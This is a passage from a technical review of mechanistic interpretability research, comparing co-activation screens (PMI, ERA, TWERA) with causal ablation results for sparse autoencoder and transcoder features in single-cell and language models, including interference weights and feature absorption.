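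The co-activation graph comes from an atlas of these features, Kendiukhov (2026), *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*. For each of three pairs of layers (0 and 5, 5 and 11, and 11 and 17), Kendiukhov encoded the same 500,000 Geneformer tokens at both layers and computed the PMI between features in the earlier layer and features in the later one. Two features count as co-active only when both are among the 32 active on the same token, so the graph can omit pairs that influence each other across tokens.

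For the ablation graph, he chose 30 source features in each of layers 0, 5, 11 and 15, which makes 120. He ran Geneformer on 200 cells of K562, a leukemia cell line, and zeroed one source feature at a time while leaving the autoencoder's error term in place. He then recorded how every feature in the later layers changed. The effect size for a later feature is

d = (average change across cells) / (standard deviation of that change)

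A pair counts as a causal edge if d is above 0.5 or below −0.5 and the target changes in the same direction as its average change in more than 70% of cells. Kendiukhov calls the second requirement consistency.

These rules favor consistent effects over large ones. A target that falls by 0.01 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.005, has a d of −2 and easily qualifies. A target that falls by 5 in one cell out of ten and stays the same in the others has a d of −0.33 and also fails the consistency requirement. The ablation graph therefore leaves out strong effects that are confined to a few cells.

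### Target overlap and chance

A feature is a causal target if at least one source has an edge to it, and a co-activation target if PMI links it to at least one feature in the earlier layer. Target overlap is the share of causal targets that are also co-activation targets. The last two columns of the table show the overlap expected by chance.

| Layers | Co-activation targets | Causal targets | Reported overlap | Chance, all 4,608 features | Chance, active features only |
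|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 4,101 | 1,113 | 90.6% | 89.0% | 89.6% |
| 5 to 11 | 4,369 | 996 | 94.8% | 94.8% | 95.0% |
| 11 to 17 | 4,205 | 881 | 91.7% | 91.3% | 91.8% |

In layer 5, 4,101 of the 4,608 features (89.0%) are co-activation targets. If the causal targets were a random sample of the layer's features, about the same share of them would be co-activation targets too. A slightly better comparison leaves out the 10 to 32 features per layer that never fired on 100,000 test tokens, since these are unlikely to appear in either graph. With those features excluded, the overlap at layer 5 is 1,008 features, compared with 997 expected by chance, a difference of 1.2 standard deviations. At layers 11 and 17, the overlap is slightly below chance.

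The list of co-activation targets would be close to useless as a screen. At layer 5, 25% of the features on the list are causal targets, compared with 22% of the active features not on it. At layers 11 and 17, the share is slightly lower for features on the list than for the rest.

The comparison does not report the PMI cutoff for counting a feature as a target. In the atlas, Kendiukhov defines strong links between layers as those with a PMI above 3, meaning that the two features co-fire more than eight times as often as they would if they were independent. For links within a layer, he uses a permutation test. Even a PMI cutoff of 3 is not very selective when each feature has thousands of possible partners. Of the earlier-layer features with any link in the atlas, 97% to nearly 100% have at least one above that cutoff.

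The larger problem is that target overlap doesn't compare pairs, which a better cutoff would not fix. If ablating A changes P, and P co-fires with B, then P counts toward the overlap even though neither pair is in both graphs. Kendiukhov reports that the two graphs have no source feature in common, because he chose the ablation sources for their biological annotations and the co-activation sources for how often they co-activate. No pair in the comparison therefore has both a PMI score and an ablation result, so the comparison can't show how many of the pairs kept by a screen are causal or how many edges the screen misses.

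The absence of shared sources is puzzling, because the atlas lists co-activation links for 4,604 of the 4,608 features in layer 0. These must include at least 26 of the 30 features that Kendiukhov ablated there. He presumably compared the ablation results with only part of the co-activation graph.

### How common causal edges are

In the later study that included the triplets, Kendiukhov ablated almost every feature in layer 5 of Geneformer (all 4,065 that fire on at least 0.1% of tokens) and measured the effects on layers 6, 11 and 17. He found 1,393,850 causal edges among the 56.2 million pairs tested (4,065 × 3 × 4,608), a base rate of about 2.5%.

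| Target layer | Edges | Share of pairs | Edges per source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 694,646 | 3.7% | 171 |
| 11 | 443,381 | 2.4% | 109 |
| 17 | 255,823 | 1.4% | 63 |

Edges are unevenly distributed among the sources. The median source has 284 edges across the three layers, the most connected one has 2,138, and eight have none. Ablating the most connected feature affects 15% of its possible targets, so a random pair with that source is six times as likely to be an edge as an average pair.

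At a base rate of 2.5%, a screen that keeps the top 1% of pairs finds at most 40% of the edges, even if every pair it keeps is causal. Its precision can be at most 40 times that of random testing. The limit was 500 times in the invented example at the start, where 0.2% of pairs were related.

The base rate also depends on the cells. With one set of dictionaries, trained on several tissues, ablating a layer-0 feature in K562 cells affected an average of 236 features in layer 5, or 5.1% of them. In a mixture of immune, kidney and lung cells, the average was 75, or 1.6%. Kendiukhov suggests that the second average was lower because he had selected the source features for their annotations in K562 data, which made them less relevant to other cells.

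### Small samples and inconsistent totals

The exhaustive map uses only 20 cells per source, so some edges could arise by chance. Suppose a target's change is roughly normally distributed across all K562 cells, with a mean of zero. In a random sample of 20 cells, its d will be above 0.5 or below −0.5 about 3.7% of the time. The consistency requirement removes some of these cases, but 3.7% is higher than the base rate, so chance could in principle explain a large share of the edges. With 200 cells, such an edge would almost never occur.

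Two comparisons suggest that most of the edges are real. Chance edges should be about equally common in every later layer, but the number of edges falls by 63% between layers 6 and 17. The 30 layer-5 sources that Kendiukhov tested on 200 cells also had about 191 edges each in layer 6 and 62 in layer 17, close to the 171 and 63 in the 20-cell map. This second comparison is weaker than it looks because those 30 features were not a random sample. If they were more connected than average, chance edges in the 20-cell map could have hidden the difference.

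The selective and exhaustive studies found nearly equal numbers of edges per source in each target layer, averaging 116 for the selective study's layer 5 sources and 114 for the exhaustive study. The selective study's table of results by source layer gives 41,684 edges for the 30 sources in layer 5, or 1,389 each, spread over 12 later layers. The exhaustive study found 343 edges per source but measured only three later layers. Kendiukhov reports a large gap, with 1,737 edges per source in the selective study and 343 in the exhaustive one, and suggests that the smaller number of cells may explain it. But the 1,737 comes from dividing the selective study's total of 52,116 edges by 30, and that total covers all 120 sources.

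The total of 52,116 edges is also inconsistent with the counts for the four source layers, which add up to 164,872. Out of 5.1 million tested pairs, the two totals imply base rates of 1.0% and 3.2%. For scGPT, the reported total is 31,380, but the counts by layer add up to 102,547. The larger numbers are more plausible. In scGPT, the seven features that Kendiukhov lists as the most connected together have 30,777 edges, so a total of 31,380 would leave only 603 for the other 83 sources.

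Another scGPT figure may be wrong. Kendiukhov writes that the edges lead to 1,960 distinct targets, or 95.7% of the 2,048 features in a layer. The atlas gives the same two numbers for the layer-4 features that *co-activation* links to layer 0. The match may be a coincidence, but it is a reason to check the scGPT results before relying on them.

### Falls and rises

Ablating the source feature can lower or raise the target's activation. The difference matters for a co-activation screen because only a decrease requires both features to fire in the same input. Kendiukhov reports the shares of decreases and increases for four combinations of model, dictionary and cells, using the smaller edge totals.

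| Model | Dictionary trained on | Cells tested | Edges | Falls | Rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneformer | K562 | K562 | 52,116 | 80.1% | 19.9% |
| Geneformer | K562 and three tissues | K562 | 8,298 | 79.9% | 20.1% |
| Geneformer | K562 and three tissues | Three tissues | 5,098 | 89.4% | 10.6% |
| scGPT | Three tissues | Three tissues | 31,380 | 65.5% | 34.5% |

The paper calls an effect "inhibitory" if the target feature's activation falls when the source feature is turned off, and "excitatory" if it rises. Most readers would expect the reverse, because a source normally supports a target that falls without it.

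The consistency requirement makes the exclusion rule for falls much stronger. A fall counts as an edge only if it occurs in more than 70% of the 200 cells, and both features must fire somewhere in each of those cells. A researcher could therefore discard every pair of features that both fire in 140 cells or fewer without losing any fall that meets Kendiukhov's definition. As before, the counts must be over whole inputs, here cells, rather than single tokens.

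This rule is exact but may discard few pairs. An average feature fires about 14 times per cell, so two average features both fire in almost every cell. A fall also does not imply a high PMI. If two features fire independently but often enough to appear in every cell, their PMI is about zero, yet ablating one can still lower the other. The 80% therefore does not measure the share of edges that a PMI screen finds.

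If two features are never active in the same cell, any ablation edge between them must be an increase in the target's activation. Kendiukhov's counts of increases therefore imply that such edges make up at most a fifth of all edges for Geneformer in K562 cells and at most about a third for scGPT. The true shares could be much smaller, since a target whose activation increases may already have been active in the same cells.

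When ablating a source feature raises a target feature's activation, Kendiukhov infers that the source had been suppressing the target. Some of these rises probably occur instead because TopK autoencoders replace any feature that drops out with another, as in Li's experiments. A researcher could measure this effect by checking whether the target's score before TopK selection also rises.

### Sources chosen for their annotations

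Kendiukhov chose the 30 sources in each layer by counting the statistically significant matches between their most characteristic genes and databases of known biology, giving stronger matches more weight. This makes the edges easier to interpret, but the sources may not be typical of the whole dictionary.

In Kendiukhov's exhaustive map, whether a feature has an annotation appears largely unrelated to how many edges it has. Of the 20 layer-5 features with the most edges, 8 have no annotation. Chance would give about 9, since 46% of all the tested features have none. Kendiukhov argues from those 8 that selecting sources by annotation systematically misses important features, but it appears to miss them about as often as it misses other features.

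The selection is more likely to distort what the edges seem to connect. In the selective study, 52.9% of the edges between annotated features share at least one biological term, which Kendiukhov describes as far above chance. As with the target overlap, the percentage means little without a baseline, and he does not report how often random pairs with the same sources share a term. The sources were the most heavily annotated features in their layers, and some share more than 100 terms with a single target, so they would probably share terms with many features that they do not affect.

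### From cells to text

Several of these numbers would change in a language model. The consistency requirement, for example, would exclude most sources, because ablating a feature that appears in only 2.5% of text blocks could never change a target in 70% of them. A researcher would have to calculate d and consistency only on text where the source fires, which would also include the strong but rare effects that Kendiukhov's criterion leaves out.

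The base rate would probably be lower in a larger dictionary, because the typical feature would have fewer opportunities to respond to an ablation. When 32 features are active per token, an ablation can change at most 64 features at that token, which is 1.4% of a 4,608-feature dictionary but only 0.006% of a million-feature one. These percentages do not directly limit the base rate, since an edge can combine effects from many tokens.

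Cells from a single cell line are much more alike than documents on different subjects, and most features fire in nearly all the cells. In text, many pairs of features never fire in the same sequence, so the exclusion rules should remove far more pairs. Geneformer lets every token influence every other token, so researchers cannot use token order to exclude pairs, as they can in left-to-right models.

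### A comparison of every pair

No experiment discussed so far, in cells or in text, ablates pairs sampled across all levels of co-activation and reports both error rates. For Geneformer, most of the data needed to do this already exist. The exhaustive map contains ablation results for 18.7 million feature pairs between layers 5 and 11, of which 443,381 are edges, and the atlas study computed PMI between features in the same two layers.

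A researcher could combine the two by giving each of these pairs a PMI score and calculating the screen's precision and recall over a range of cutoffs. If PMI carried no information about causal edges, precision would be 2.4% at every cutoff, and a screen that kept 5% of the pairs would keep 5% of the edges. The comparison should separate edges where ablation lowers the target feature's activation from edges where ablation raises it, since a screen may keep most edges of one kind and few of the other.

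Edges that appear by chance in the 20-cell samples would make the screen look worse than it is. Suppose a third of the edges in the map are due to chance, and a screen that keeps 5% of the pairs finds 60% of the real edges but only 5% of the chance ones. Its measured recall would be 42%. To correct for this, researchers could ablate a random sample of the sources again in new cells and count only the edges that appear both times.

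## Connection weights filtered by co-activation

The weights of a model and its transcoders contain information about feature pairs that co-activation counts do not. A researcher can use these weights to compute the direct connection between any two transcoder features without running an intervention. But many of the largest connections never affect anything, so researchers at Anthropic multiply each connection weight by a co-activation statistic.

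### Large weights that do nothing

A feature in a cross-layer transcoder writes to the output of every later MLP, so its virtual weight adds up several contributions. Ameisen and colleagues define the virtual weight from source feature i to target feature j as

V_ij = (Σ_ℓ d_i,ℓ) · e_j

where d_i,ℓ is the direction that feature i writes at layer ℓ, e_j is the encoder vector of feature j, and the sum runs from the source's layer to the last layer before the target's. On a token where the source has activation a_i, this connection adds a_i V_ij to the target's score.

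All these connections pass through the same residual stream, which has far fewer dimensions than there are features. A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for at most 4,096 perpendicular directions, so a million features must overlap, and most virtual weights between them are not zero. If the directions were random and had length 1, a typical weight would be about 0.016, but the largest of a million weights into one target would be about 0.076 by chance. Training is unlikely to remove such a weight if the target's score is far below its threshold whenever the source fires.

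*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) discusses two ways to define these accidental connections, which it calls interference weights. One compares each weight with the value it would have if features did not have to share dimensions. The other removes the weight and checks whether the model's loss, its average prediction error, gets worse. Both take too much computation to apply to every pair of features in a large model, since Anthropic already trains dictionaries with tens of millions of features.

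Olah and colleagues also trained a toy model on two groups of 100 features that never occur together. The weights between the groups varied more than those within them, and some were very large and negative. Such weights add little error, because they only push down outputs that should be zero anyway.

### Two scores that combine weight and co-activation

Ameisen and colleagues filter virtual weights with expected residual attribution (ERA) and a target-weighted version of it (TWERA):

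ERA_ij = E[ 1(a_j > 0) · a_i ] · V_ij

TWERA_ij = ( E[ a_i a_j ] / E[ a_j ] ) · V_ij

E is the average over all tokens, and 1(a_j > 0) equals one where the target is active and zero elsewhere. ERA is the source's average direct contribution to the target, counting only tokens where the target is active. TWERA gives more weight to tokens where the target is strongly active, because weak activations often have several unrelated causes.

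The table shows four hypothetical targets of one source over 10,000 tokens. The source fires on 100 tokens with an activation of 2, and each target fires with an activation of 1.

| Target | Virtual weight | Tokens with target active | Tokens with both active | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 0.9 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| K | 0.3 | 100 | 50 | 0.003 | 0.3 |
| L | 0.3 | 5,000 | 50 | 0.003 | 0.006 |
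| M | 0.05 | 10 | 10 | 0.0001 | 0.1 |

J has the largest weight, but it never fires on the same token as the source, so both of its scores are zero. Zero is correct for this direct connection because the weight is positive and J is already off wherever the source fires.

K and L have the same ERA, although L shares only as many tokens with the source as chance predicts. TWERA separates them, and rewriting the formula shows why:

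TWERA_ij = V_ij · E[ a_i ] · ( E[ a_i a_j ] / ( E[ a_i ] E[ a_j ] ) )

The last factor is the observed-to-expected ratio behind PMI, computed with activations instead of counts. TWERA therefore ranks the targets of one source by weight times this ratio, and like PMI it favors rare features. For example, M has one sixth of L's weight but 17 times its TWERA. Ameisen and colleagues saw the same effect in their data, where many extremely small virtual weights had a high TWERA. They conclude that TWERA changes which connections look important far more than removing interference alone would.

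The average product of two activations also does not distinguish features that activate together often but weakly from features that do so rarely but strongly. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) makes this point about a related score. A researcher choosing tokens for an ablation would want to know which case applies.

Ameisen and colleagues illustrate TWERA with a feature that makes an 18-layer research model name a game. Most of the feature's largest virtual weights connect it to features with no clear relation to games. Sorting by TWERA instead gives many more top connections that make sense, including one to a feature for Ultimate frisbee. This improvement is weak evidence that the connections matter, because any score based on co-activation will rank features on related subjects higher.

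Both scores correct one error of a plain co-activation screen, which is selecting pairs that fire together but aren't connected. In the invented network, B and P co-fire on 90 tokens, but nothing connects them, so their virtual weight and both scores are zero. In a real dictionary, the weight would be small but nonzero by chance, so the pair would rank low instead of being excluded.

Both scores still miss some causal relations. A switches Q off with a weight of −2, so the two never fire together and both scores are zero, even though ablating A switches Q on at 100 tokens. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that TWERA handles such inhibition poorly. Both scores also leave out effects that travel through attention or a third feature, so one feature can affect another even when the virtual weight between them is zero.

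### Unused weights in an 18-layer model

In an appendix, Ameisen and colleagues measured how many virtual weights connect features that never co-fire. They sampled 1,000 features that help the 18-layer model with addition, spread evenly over its layers, and computed all their incoming and outgoing weights. They then checked which connected pairs ever co-fired in about 150 million tokens.

Most of the smallest weights connected features that never co-fired, and in many size ranges fewer than 10% connected a pair that did. Rare features would produce this pattern by chance. The largest dictionary for this model has 10 million features, with 88 active per token, so two features of average frequency that fire independently should co-fire about 0.01 times in 150 million tokens.

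The largest positive weights are more informative, because a strong positive connection should tend to make the target fire when the source does. Yet even among weights beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion were unused. Ameisen and colleagues say this suggests interference but doesn't prove it, since the sample may lack text in which these connections are used. Large negative weights are harder to judge, because they may be the reason the two features never fire together.

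*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes these as weights in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but the appendix itself refers only to the 18-layer model.

### Testing weights in a one-layer model

Turner and colleagues then removed individual virtual weights from a running model. This was practical because the model is small, with one layer, 2.9 million parameters and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. They trained a transcoder with 4,096 features on its MLP and rewrote the model as 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and output tokens. The rewritten model gives exactly the same outputs as the original if the transcoder's error is added back.

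They measured two properties of each weight. *Effectiveness* estimates how much the model's output probabilities change when the weight is removed. *Helpfulness* is the average increase in loss when the weight is removed, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness. For a weight w leading to output token j,

effectiveness = ½ w² · E[ s² p_j (1 − p_j) ]

where s is the source's activation and p_j is the probability that the model gives to token j. The average plays the same role as the co-activation factor in ERA. It is large only if token j is a plausible continuation, but not a certain one, when the source is active.

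Suppose a source fires on one token in 1,000 with an activation of 1. Its weight of 2 to an output token with a probability of one in a million has an effectiveness of 2 × 10⁻⁹. Its weight of 1 to a token with a probability of 20% has an effectiveness of 8 × 10⁻⁵, 40,000 times as much.

The main example in the paper comes from the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", where the model has to predict "E" after the token "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" to an output token is the one to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Other parts of the model outweigh this connection, so its effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the most effective weights from "IN". Its small effect always makes the prediction worse. When Turner and colleagues sorted the same weights by effectiveness, "T" came first and "E" second.

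Large weights are sometimes very helpful. For example, the largest weights for a feature that fires on Chinese text lead to the bytes that begin Chinese characters.

### What can be removed

Turner and colleagues removed virtual weights, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text. The full model's loss was 3.38 nats. Removing 70% of the weights raised it by about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. Removing the smallest weights first raised the loss far more. When only 1% of the weights remained, roughly as many as the original model has parameters, the model performed much worse.

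They also measured the helpfulness of 1,111 weights spread over the whole range of effectiveness. The least effective weights had almost no effect on the loss, and the most effective ones were all helpful. In between, helpful and harmful weights were mixed. In a feature for the ends of French words, for example, the largest weights lead to tokens in Arabic script. Sorting by effectiveness moves those down the list but still leaves harmful weights among the helpful ones near the top. This kind of filter can discard most weights with little computation, but identifying the helpful weights in the middle range requires a direct test.

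In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 48% had positive average helpfulness, though many of these effects were too small to distinguish from zero. Keeping only the most helpful 2.4% of all weights would preserve an estimated 90% of the total helpfulness, and keeping 13.6% would preserve 99%. These estimates are sums of the effects of removing one weight at a time, so they don't account for interactions between weights.

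Because of this concentration, plain recall can understate how useful a screen is. A screen that misses most of the helpful connections may still find nearly all of the important ones. Olah and colleagues reached a similar view in their toy model, where scores that take little compute looked more promising when judged by the share of the benefit they captured than by the number of real weights they found.

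### Agreement with the co-activation scores

Turner and colleagues treat ERA and TWERA as approximations of effectiveness and describe the measures as "quite similar". Their evidence is a scatter plot of about 27,000 weights, and they give no correlation coefficient in the text.

The plot also uses a modified version of expected attribution, which computes what a feature's activation would be without a given incoming weight. This version counts weights that keep the feature off, while the original ERA scores them zero. The plot therefore can't show how well the original scores agree with effectiveness for inhibitory connections.

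Inhibition matters even in this small model. One feature fires strongly on line breaks in code, although the direct weight from the line-break token is only weakly positive. Negative weights from other whitespace tokens are among its most effective inputs. Attention provides similar input on line breaks and other whitespace, and the negative weights cancel that input on the other whitespace. TWERA would assign little importance to these weights, because the feature is weakly active or silent on the tokens they come from.

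Measuring inhibition takes more computation. With a million target features and 100 active sources, it would require checking 100 million pairs per token, whereas 100 active targets would give only 10,000 co-firing pairs. Turner and colleagues say that their measures do not scale well to frontier models, and that further work on scalable approximations like ERA and TWERA may be useful. They expect a better set of features to help more than a more accurate score, because even a perfect score would leave tens of millions of helpful weights in their one-layer model.

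Olah and colleagues compared such scores with the effect on the loss in their toy model. They tested the raw weight, expected attribution, the target-weighted version and how often a weight has any effect. However, the input features in this model occur independently, so the comparison leaves out the main cause of false positives in real text, which is unrelated features co-firing because of a shared topic.

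*Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) replaces the formula with training. The method learns an importance score for each component by repeatedly keeping a random number of the top-scoring components and adjusting the scores to reduce the loss. It ranked first on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which tests how well a method finds the components that matter for a task, with an average score of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. The benchmark covers attention heads, MLPs and the connections between them, but not virtual weights between features. Unlike ERA and TWERA, the method has to run the model repeatedly to train its scores.

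### Dependence on the dataset

Unlike virtual weights, ERA and TWERA depend on the text used to compute them. Suppose a connection has a virtual weight of 0.3, and the source's average activation when the target fires is 1 in one body of text and 0.1 in another. TWERA is then 0.3 in the first and 0.03 in the second. In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) object that TWERA often departs far from the raw weights, which makes its results sensitive to the choice of text.

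The objection is weaker against a screen than against a description of the model meant to hold for all text. The result of an ablation also depends on the inputs, so a screen should use text similar to that in the causal test. A researcher who scores pairs on general web text and then tests them on legal contracts could discard connections that are used only on contracts. Steering is a harder case because it can cause previously unused weights to have an effect.

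Golimblevskaia and colleagues do not use co-activation statistics. For each feature, they find incoming weights more than three standard deviations above the average, collect the tokens associated with those source features, and keep only the tokens that activate the target when they run the model. The last step is important because about 22 of 16,384 normally distributed weights would exceed that threshold by chance.

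This check confirms that a token activates the target, but not that a particular source feature causes the activation. It is also meant for features that respond to a token regardless of context. Golimblevskaia and colleagues cannot use it to check the output tokens that a feature promotes, and a large output weight can be misleading, as the weight from "IN" to "utions" shows.

Another option is to accept the dependence and study one narrow task. Ameisen and colleagues restricted their analysis of addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku to features active on at least 10 of 10,000 addition prompts. Most of the virtual weights among these features made sense without further filtering. This selection is a loose co-activation screen, because it keeps only features that fire on addition prompts, though not necessarily on the same ones.

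Researchers can also train the dictionary to have fewer connections. Drori's post *sparsely connected cross layer transcoders* describes transcoders in which two features are either connected or not, so researchers don't have to choose a cutoff afterward. Turner and colleagues caution that making weights sparse doesn't necessarily preserve what the model does.

### Two graphs of one textbook

In *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026) built a co-occurrence graph and a weight-based graph from the same filtered set of features. They used public dictionaries for Gemma 2 at layers 20 and 21 and kept features more typical of a biology textbook than of textbooks on history and geology.

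Their co-occurrence graph links features in the same layer by Jaccard overlap, counting two features as present together when both fire strongly enough in the same sentence. Their mechanism graph instead links features at layer 20 to features at layer 21 through a transcoder with about 16,000 features of its own. The basic strength of a link from feature a to feature b is

M_ab = Σ_k (d_a · r_k)⁺ (w_k · e_b)⁺

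where d_a is the direction that stands for feature a, r_k and w_k are the directions that transcoder feature k reads and writes, and e_b is the encoder vector of feature b. The plus signs mean that negative values count as zero, so the graph leaves out inhibition.

Winnicki and colleagues did not measure how well the two graphs agree, and they did not ablate any features. They write that a link in the mechanism graph is not "a literal claim of unique causal structure".

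They evaluated only the co-occurrence graph, by comparing it with the textbook's structure. At the sentence level, links between features from the same chapter made up 87% of the total link strength, partly because the filter favored features concentrated in particular chapters. This is a good result for a map of concepts, but many links may reflect only a shared topic, which is a problem for a causal screen.

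Comparing the two published graphs would not answer the question because they have no pairs in common. One links features within a layer, and the other links features across layers. The mechanism graphs for individual sentences also include a link only where the source, the transcoder feature and the target are all active on the same token, so every linked pair co-fires by construction.

M_ab depends only on weights, so it would allow a fairer comparison. A researcher could count how often each layer-20 feature fires on the same token as each layer-21 feature, compare these counts with M_ab, and ablate a sample of the pairs where the two disagree. The pairs with a strong link that never co-fire would show how many of the large weights are interference. How many causal edges run by other routes could be estimated from the pairs that co-fire often without a strong link.

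## Causal dependence between features that do not fire together

A co-activation screen discards a causal edge whenever the source and the target fire on the same token too rarely. Suppression causes this in the invented network, where A keeps Q off, and it may explain some of Kendiukhov's edges in single-cell models, 11% to 35% of which were rises. The screen can also discard edges because features compete for a limited number of active slots, because some features stay off on words they seem to describe, or because attention lets a feature at one token affect a feature at another.

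Two rare features can also, just by chance, never fire together, even in a billion tokens, and such pairs may matter more than their frequency suggests. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) compared firing rates with causal importance in 20 autoencoders. Rarely firing features were more likely than frequently firing ones to be causal in the gated and ReLU autoencoders, but less likely in the TopK ones.

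### Competition for active slots

Suppose a TopK dictionary keeps two features per token, and the three highest scores for a token are 0.90, 0.50 and 0.49. If an ablation in an earlier layer raises the third score by only 0.02, the third feature's activation rises from zero to 0.51 and the second's falls from 0.50 to zero.

In Li's five public TopK pairs, ablation changed the set of active features in 74% to 89% of cases. In those cases, features that switched on or off accounted for an average of 73% to 84% of the squared change in activations, with newly active features alone accounting for 33% to 39%. The newly active features had been off at the token where the source fired, so the ablation affected features that were not firing with the source.

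A public pair of ReLU autoencoders for the same model and layers as one of the TopK pairs gives a very different result. Ablations switched at least one later feature on or off in 69% of cases, but the features that switched accounted for only 5% of the squared change, and the newly active ones for 1%. A ReLU feature's activation grows from zero without a jump as its score becomes positive. Differences in training software and context length between the two releases may also contribute.

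If we include the ablations that left the active set unchanged, newly active features account on average for 28% to 31% of the squared change in the TopK pairs and less than 1% in the ReLU pair. These averages are upper limits on the share that goes to feature pairs that never co-fire, because a target that is off at one token may co-fire with the same source at many others. They do not measure a screen's miss rate, which also depends on pairs that co-fire occasionally but fall below the screen's cutoff. Measuring that rate would require each pair's co-activation count over a large body of text. Li held all other tokens fixed, so the figures exclude effects on later tokens.

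Many of these effects may matter little to the model. The features that switch on or off change the reconstruction by a median of 1.25 to 1.72 times as much as the model's own activation vector changes, and the error term cancels the excess. In a test of subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, newly active features accounted for only 8% of the effect on the model's preference for the correct verb form. Missing these features may therefore matter little for explaining the output, although the test covered only one task and one pair of layers.

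Li proposes a remedy called the margin graph, which uses gradients to predict how every later score will change and then selects the top k again. It identified newly active features with a precision of 80% to 90% and a recall of 82% to 92%. But predicting the effects of 48 interventions at one token took 10.3 milliseconds on an A100 graphics processor, while running the layer again took 2.9 milliseconds, the shortest time of any remedy Li tested at this number of interventions. Running the layer again is also exact, and a single run gives the change in all 32,768 later features, whether or not they ever co-fire with the source.

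A screen could also catch some of these pairs during counting by recording the inactive features closest to the activation cutoff. With 16 active features per token, it could also store the next 16 and count a target as present if it is in the top 32. This would double the number of additions. Li supplied the true number of newly active features on one pair of layers and picked the inactive features closest to the cutoff, and 43% of the picks were right. These features are therefore informative, but Li did not test them as a screen.

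### Feature absorption

The word "elephant" starts with e and refers to an animal. A dictionary with one feature for each property would need both features to describe the word, but training favors fewer active features. The dictionary can use one fewer by adding the "starts with e" direction to the elephant feature and leaving the "starts with e" feature off on that word. This is called feature absorption, and it keeps the two features from ever firing on the same token.

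Let u be the direction for "starts with e" and v the direction for "elephant", both of length 1 and perpendicular to each other. The activation vector x is u on a word such as "eagle" and u + v on "elephant". An absorbing dictionary can represent both words exactly with one active feature each:

elephant feature: activation = ReLU( (u + v) · x − 1 ), direction = u + v

"starts with e" feature: activation = ReLU( (u − v) · x ), direction = u

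On "eagle", the two activations are 0 and 1. On "elephant", they are 1 and 0.

Whether a screen classifies a pair correctly can depend on which dictionaries absorb. Suppose the screen keeps any pair that co-fires, and the next layer copies x unchanged. The dictionaries before and after that layer can each either absorb "starts with e" into the elephant feature or keep the two directions separate. The table shows how ablating the earlier elephant feature affects the later "starts with e" feature on the word "elephant".

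| Earlier dictionary | Later dictionary | Do the two features co-fire? | Later feature before and after | Screen's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | Separate | Yes | 1, 1 | False positive |
| Separate | Absorbing | No | 0, 1 | Missed pair |
| Absorbing | Separate | Yes | 1, 0 | Correctly kept |
| Absorbing | Absorbing | No | 0, 0 | Correctly discarded |

In the second row, removing v leaves u, which switches on the later "starts with e" feature. The model just copies the vector, so this edge exists only because of how the later dictionary divides it up.

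Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, documented a real case in Gemma 2 2B. One feature at layer 3 fires on most words that start with S, but not on "short". A second feature fires on variants of "short", and its direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction found by a linear probe. The first feature's similarity is about five times as high, but the second feature fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of the probe's direction. Ablating the second feature had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the word's first letter. When they removed the probe's direction from this feature before ablating it, the effect disappeared.

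Chanin and colleagues also trained autoencoders on artificial data with four known variables. The dictionary recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one variable occurred only with another, the dictionary absorbed the more general one. Variables that co-occur strongly in the model can therefore have a co-activation count of zero in the dictionary.

"A is for Absorption" measured absorption in language models by training a probe for each first letter and looking for words that the probe classified correctly but on which none of the letter's main features fired. It counted a word as absorbed if one feature had a clearly larger ablation effect than all others and pointed at least slightly in the probe's direction. Absorption occurred in every dictionary tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. The true rate is probably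 higher, because this method overlooks words where several features share the absorbed direction or the main feature fires weakly.

The simplest remedy for absorption is to choose a narrower or less sparse dictionary. Chanin and colleagues showed that width and sparsity affect the rate of absorption, but no setting they tried eliminated it, and they did not test how these settings affect a co-activation screen.

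### Features with the same effect

The probes need labeled examples, which are easy to generate for first letters but not for most concepts. In a small project on Gemma 2 2B, researchers therefore tried to find absorption without labels. They searched a dictionary for pairs of features that never fire on the same token but have similar effects. To compare effects, they ablated each feature, recorded the change in every feature of a later dictionary, and computed the cosine similarity between these lists of changes.

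The method did not work well. If it could separate absorbed pairs from the rest, the similarities should have formed two groups. They formed only one, and pairs that looked like absorption appeared at both ends of the range. Some pairs with similar effects had no apparent connection. Others had not co-fired in about a million prompts but did once someone wrote a suitable one. The method also fails if the later dictionary has absorbed the same direction. In the last row of the table, for example, ablating the elephant feature does not affect the later "starts with e" feature, so the elephant feature and the earlier "starts with e" feature show no effect in common.

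Features that each respond to a single token can also be a false lead. A feature for "Barack" and one for "Obama" can never fire on the same token, but both may have similar effects, without any feature absorption, because they point to the same man. A same-token screen could still miss a joint effect. If either name is enough for the model to identify the man later in the sentence, ablating both features throughout the sentence could do more damage than the two separate ablations combined.

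Two features may have a co-activation count of zero only because the sample lacked text that activates both. To check this, the researchers suggest asking a language model to write text in which both features should fire. Given the descriptions "starts with e" and "related to pachyderms", the model might produce "elephant". If both features fire on that word, the earlier count of zero resulted from a gap in the sample. If only one does, absorption is a likely explanation. No single word could activate both the "Barack" and "Obama" features, so a failure to find one would not suggest absorption.

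The researchers did not test this proposal. Running a few prompts per pair would take little computation, but the method relies on accurate feature descriptions and needs a shortlist of pairs, since nobody could write prompts for billions of them. Any edge it found would apply only to text like those prompts, so measuring how often the edge matters would still require ordinary text.

### Similar directions as a shortcut

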